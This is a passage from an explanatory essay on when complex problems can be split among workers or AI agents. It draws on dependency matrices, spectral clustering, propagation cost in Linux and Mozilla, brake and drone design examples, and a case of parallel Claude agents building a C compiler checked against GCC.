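How well tearing works depends on numbers that the Xs don't show. Suppose the loaded frame weighs 400 grams plus 1.2 grams for every gram of battery, since a heavier battery needs a stronger frame. For a short flight, the battery must weigh a quarter as much as the loaded frame. If the team guesses 200 grams for the battery, the loaded frame weighs 640 grams and needs a battery of 160. Repeating the calculation from 160 gives 148, then 144, and the answer settles near 143. Each round cuts the error by 70 percent.

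Suppose a longer flight requires the battery to make up three quarters of the loaded weight. The right answer is then 3,000 grams, but each round removes only a tenth of the error, so after ten rounds the team has reached about 2,000. If the battery has to make up nine tenths of the weight, every round calls for a heavier battery than the last and no such drone can fly, yet its matrix is the same as that of the other two drones.

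Eppinger and colleagues therefore replaced the Xs with numbers. In a simple version, a dependence is high if a task can't begin without the information, medium if the task can begin but can't finish without it, and low if the designer needs it only to check that the results are compatible. A dependence also counts as weak if people can predict the missing information well enough to start from a guess. In another version, each number is the share of a task's work that must be redone after a round of work on another task. The eigenvalues of that matrix show how quickly the rework dies out, and the patterns that die out most slowly show which tasks cause most of it.

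### Groups and indirect links

Reordering is less useful when every part affects every other part a little, because the whole matrix then becomes one block. Eppinger and colleagues often found matrices crowded with such weak dependences. Spectral clustering uses the strengths of the links to look for groups. The planner makes a matrix in which each off-diagonal entry is minus the strength of the link between two parts, and each diagonal entry is the sum of one part's link strengths. The planner then lists the matrix's eigenvalues from smallest to largest. If the strengths were the heat coefficients in Simon's building, these eigenvalues would be the rates at which temperature differences fade.

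The smallest eigenvalue is always zero. If a few small ones come before a large jump, called the spectral gap, the items probably form as many groups as there are small eigenvalues. The table shows three ways to link six items.

| Links | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|
| Two groups of three, with links of 10 inside each and one link of 1 between them | 0, 0.6, 30, 30, 30, 31.4 |
| A chain with links of 10 | 0, 2.7, 10, 20, 30, 37.3 |
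| Every pair linked with strength 10 | 0, 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 |

The jump from 0.6 to 30 indicates two groups. The pattern for 0.6 is positive for one group and negative for the other, so it shows which items belong together. The chain has no comparable jump, although chains, like the road of asphalt and concrete, are among the easiest problems to split. A missing jump therefore means only that no grouping stands out, and the problem may still be possible to split.

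Indirect links matter too. In *Hidden Structure*, Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak (2014) define propagation cost as the share of a system that a change to a randomly chosen component could affect, either directly or through other components. The drone has only 10 of the 30 possible direct links between its six tasks, but a change to one task can affect four of the six on average, counting the task itself, so the propagation cost is 67 percent.

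*Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, 2006) compared the Linux operating system with the web browser Mozilla, which began as a commercial product. The first version of Mozilla was less modular than Linux, but a deliberate redesign made it more modular than Linux.

*Hidden Structure* reports that in an early version of Mozilla, 561 of nearly 1,700 files formed a "Core" in which every file depended, directly or indirectly, on every other. In total, 1,009 files, including the Core, each depended on at least 768 files, which alone makes the propagation cost at least 27 percent. The redesign of December 1998 was meant to make the program easier for outside contributors to work on. After the redesign, the Core fell from 33 percent of the files to 15, and the same calculation gives about 10 percent. The Core of Linux shrank from just over 10 percent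 of the files in early releases to just over 4 percent in version 2.2.

Counting direct links would not have revealed Mozilla's problem. Mozilla's score on a standard measure of direct coupling was 5.39, close to the 4.86 of a commercial program whose Core was only 3.5 percent of its files. The folder structure is no better a guide. In one release of Linux, the 118 files of the Core were spread over eight of the ten main folders, so giving each folder to a separate worker would have divided the Core among eight workers.

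But a bad score may be due to the design rather than the problem. Baldwin and colleagues compared two financial programs of almost the same size, and the Core made up 3.4 percent of the open-source program and 69.6 percent of the commercial one. In *Exploring the Duality between Product and Organizational Architectures*, MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012) compared five such pairs and found that the potential for a change to spread was up to eight times as high in one program as in another that did the same job. Propagation cost also counts every path a change could take, including paths where an interface usually stops it.

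### Five tests to run early

Most people with a hard question have no source code to analyse, and drawing a matrix requires some of the understanding they lack, which is the circularity objection again. They can still test a proposed split on a few subquestions before committing everyone to it. These should include the subquestions that look hardest, because easy ones tend to pass even when the split is bad.

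One test is whether the planner can write down the subquestion and the form of its answer in advance. "Give the number of children in this study, their ages and the main result" passes. "Design the frame" fails if the planner has to add "once you know the battery". It is also a bad sign if explaining the task takes longer than doing it.

A problem may not split well if workers' answers change when they get more context. To test this, the planner gives a subquestion to some workers alone, and to others together with the whole problem. This is the reverse of the deletion test that Yuan and colleagues proposed. If workers with the same information disagree on 10 percent of subquestions, then 12 percent disagreement between those with and without the context is not a concern, but 40 percent is. Someone also has to judge which answers are better, since a long context can distract a model. Any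 context that improves the answers would have to go into the subquestion or a summary, so the test also gives early warning of the handoff tax.

*If one answer changes, how many others must be redone?* To find out, the planner can change an answer and ask the other workers whether theirs still hold. Suppose each changed answer forces *r* others to be redone on average. Counting the first, one change then leads to 1 + *r* + *r*² + … changed answers. When *r* is below 1, this sum equals 1/(1 − *r*), which is 2 when *r* is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9. When *r* is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit, and the workers may go on revising one another's answers, as the designers of the heaviest drone would.

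To check whether the workers' reports grow with the problem, the planner can try a small version and then one twice as large. It is a bad sign if each report also doubles in length, and a worse one if it grows faster than the problem. The transit districts' tables of scores would grow faster if the number of shared choices doubled along with the problem.

To find out whether the answer to a subquestion can be checked without the rest of the problem, a planner can plant mistakes. The planner takes twenty answers known to be right, spoils half of them, and asks someone who sees only the subquestion, the answer and its evidence to pick out the spoiled ones. If the checker does little better than chance, errors will stay hidden until someone combines the parts.

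### A literature survey and a car's brakes

The table compares a hypothetical survey of 200 papers on whether screens harm children's sleep, with one reader for each paper, to the design of a car's brakes. Eppinger and colleagues asked engineers what they needed to know to set each brake parameter, and used the answers to draw a matrix of more than 100 parameters.

| Test | Literature survey | Brakes |
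|---|---|---|
| Question written first? | Yes for reading a paper, no for deciding what all the papers add up to | Often only with values that nobody has set yet |
| Answer changes with context? | Rarely, unless two papers use the same data | Yes for parameters in the same loop |
| Others to redo? | Usually one line of the summary | Possibly more than 30 parameters |
| Message grows? | No, each paper still gives one entry | Yes, if it has to cover every combination of shared parameters |
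| Local check? | Yes, by comparing the entry with the paper | Only in part, since some values depend on tests of a prototype |

The survey splits well as long as the group settles its definitions first. If the group decides halfway through that hours in bed don't count as sleep, the readers may have to reread all 200 papers. And if two papers report on the same children, their readers will submit two findings that look independent. Neither reader can notice this, but someone who compares the authors, dates and numbers of children across all the entries might.

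Of the tasks Yuan and colleagues tested, writing research reports is the closest to a survey. Their splitting method did slightly better than a single agent on these reports, but with DeepSeek-V4-Pro its agents wrote almost three times as much text. So even when a task splits fairly well, the gain may not justify the extra text.

Only the middle of the brake design process resists splitting. Engineers can set about a third of the parameters more or less in order, starting from the customer's requirements. They then reach a block of more than 30 parameters, including the rotor diameter and lining material, which they have to adjust together. Each round of adjustment takes a long time because engineers have to build and test prototypes to settle some of the values. The remaining details need little repetition.

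### What to do about strong coupling

The drone's designers could settle the shared decision first. If they buy a standard 150-gram battery, the loaded frame weighs 580 grams and needs a 145-gram battery, so the standard one is just enough for the short flight. This removes the loop, and the people designing the charger and the frame can start immediately. The battery is slightly heavier than necessary, and a worse choice would have been a bigger compromise.

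If the designers don't know which battery to choose, they can work out the result for each candidate. The frame's designer reports loaded weights of 520, 580 and 640 grams for batteries of 100, 150 and 200 grams. These would need batteries of 130, 145 and 160 grams, so the 150-gram battery is the smallest that works. Nobody has to redo anything, but each additional shared variable multiplies the number of cases.

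Sometimes a team can postpone one task in a loop of interdependent tasks. Eppinger and colleagues studied two firms that made nearly identical instrument clusters for General Motors. One designed the casing, wiring and optics together, which took five to ten rounds and up to six months before it could make the tools for a first prototype. The other left the wiring out of the loop and built its first prototype with crude wiring after two rounds and a few weeks. It improved the wiring for the second prototype and had the better product in the end. This worked because the wiring depended on the other two parts much more than they depended on it, and because the designers of the casing and optics knew the basic limits of the wiring.

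When a loop can't be cut, one worker or a close team can handle the whole loop. For the drone, one person would design the frame, motors and battery, and others would handle the camera, charger and price. Eppinger and colleagues advise managers to give such groups better tools and communication so they can get through rounds faster. Whether this is possible depends on the size of the largest block, since one engineer can manage three tasks but nobody could learn the 561 files of Mozilla's Core in 15 minutes.

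### Building the Linux kernel with a second compiler

Adding a local check can also make a problem divisible. In early 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a computer. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the agents produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions that cost just under $20,000. The compiler can build Linux for three types of processor.

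No agent was in charge of the work on the compiler. Each claimed a task by putting a file with the task's name in a shared folder, then merged its changes with those of the others. Dividing the work was easy at first, because the compiler failed many separate tests and each agent could fix a different failure. Once the compiler passed 99 percent of the tests, each agent worked on getting it to compile a different small program.

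Compiling the kernel, the central part of Linux, was a single large task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one. Carlini then brought in GCC, an established compiler that already builds Linux correctly. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the agents' compiler had caused no visible faults in those files. If it failed, the agent could switch some of those files back to GCC and try again.

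Suppose the kernel has 1,000 files and the new compiler gets 20 of them wrong. Compiling every file with it shows only that something is wrong. A random selection of 50 files contains one bad file on average, and an agent can find a single bad file in about six attempts by repeatedly halving the selection. Agents with different selections will mostly find different bugs. The kernel hasn't changed, but the agents can now look for its faults separately, as a burglar can set the dials of a clicking safe one at a time.

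The check missed pairs of files that worked when the agents' compiler handled either one alone but failed when it handled both. With 1,000 files there are 499,500 pairs, too many to test individually. Carlini used delta debugging, which keeps removing files from a failing selection, as long as it still fails, until only the files that cause the failure are left.

The agents failed on one part of Linux for x86 processors for another reason. Its start-up code has to fit into 32 kilobytes, but their compiler produced more than 60, so it leaves that part to GCC. All the start-up code shares this space, as the modules of Intel's Itanium shared the area of the chip. The agents can compare a file with GCC's version to check whether it works, but this doesn't tell them which file should be made smaller. The failure may also reflect the limits of the model, which Carlini thought the project had nearly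 reached. Late in the project, new features and repairs often broke things that had worked, so the project did badly on the test of how much must be redone. Carlini added stricter automatic tests of every change, but breakages remained a problem.

This remedy relied on GCC, which could already do the whole job. Someone with an open research question has no equivalent to compare with, and at best may have a partial substitute, such as an older survey that covers some of the same papers.

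### Interactions that nobody looked for

All these methods cover only the interactions that someone thought to look for. Eppinger and colleagues warn that in large projects the interactions between subsystems are "rarely known in advance". Their matrix of the brakes came from engineers and left out some of the most important loops, in which managers changed the budget or the schedule because the design could not meet a requirement. Matrices that list whole tasks instead of single parameters have the opposite fault and miss technical details. The test with more context is also limited, because the planner can supply only the context they know about.

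Shared resources are easy to miss because the parts need not exchange anything. Baldwin and colleagues describe four components that must fit in a limited space. None uses another's output, so they would look independent in a list of each one's inputs, yet making one larger leaves less room for the rest. It therefore helps to check separately which resources the parts share, such as money, weight, space or time.

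Records can reveal links that people forget to mention. A database lists which of its tables refer to one another. When Zhou and colleagues used these links to split the task of writing database queries, 56.1 percent of the queries were right, compared with 50.7 percent for a method that explores several lines of reasoning. In software, a program can read the direct links from the code, but two files may also depend on each other indirectly, for example because both assume that dates start with the day. MacCormack and colleagues describe studies that find such links by looking for files that programmers tend to change together. This requires a history of changes, which a new problem doesn't have.

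People are also more likely to overlook links between groups than within them. In a jet engine study summarised by MacCormack and colleagues, engineers usually talked to those whose parts affected their own, but mismatches were more common across team and system boundaries. *The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development* (Sosa and colleagues, 2004) adds that established organisations keep much of their knowledge of a design in their habits of communication, which makes an unfamiliar design harder for them. If planners ask such an organisation where the parts of a new product interact, the answers may be accurate for the old product instead.

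Two people who list the interactions separately can roughly estimate how many they have both missed. Suppose one finds 40, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second person found half of the first person's interactions, so the second list probably contains about half of all the interactions, which puts the total at about 60. Together they found 50, so about 10 are missing from both lists. The estimate assumes that the two people overlook interactions independently. People with the same training tend to overlook the same ones, which makes the estimate too low.
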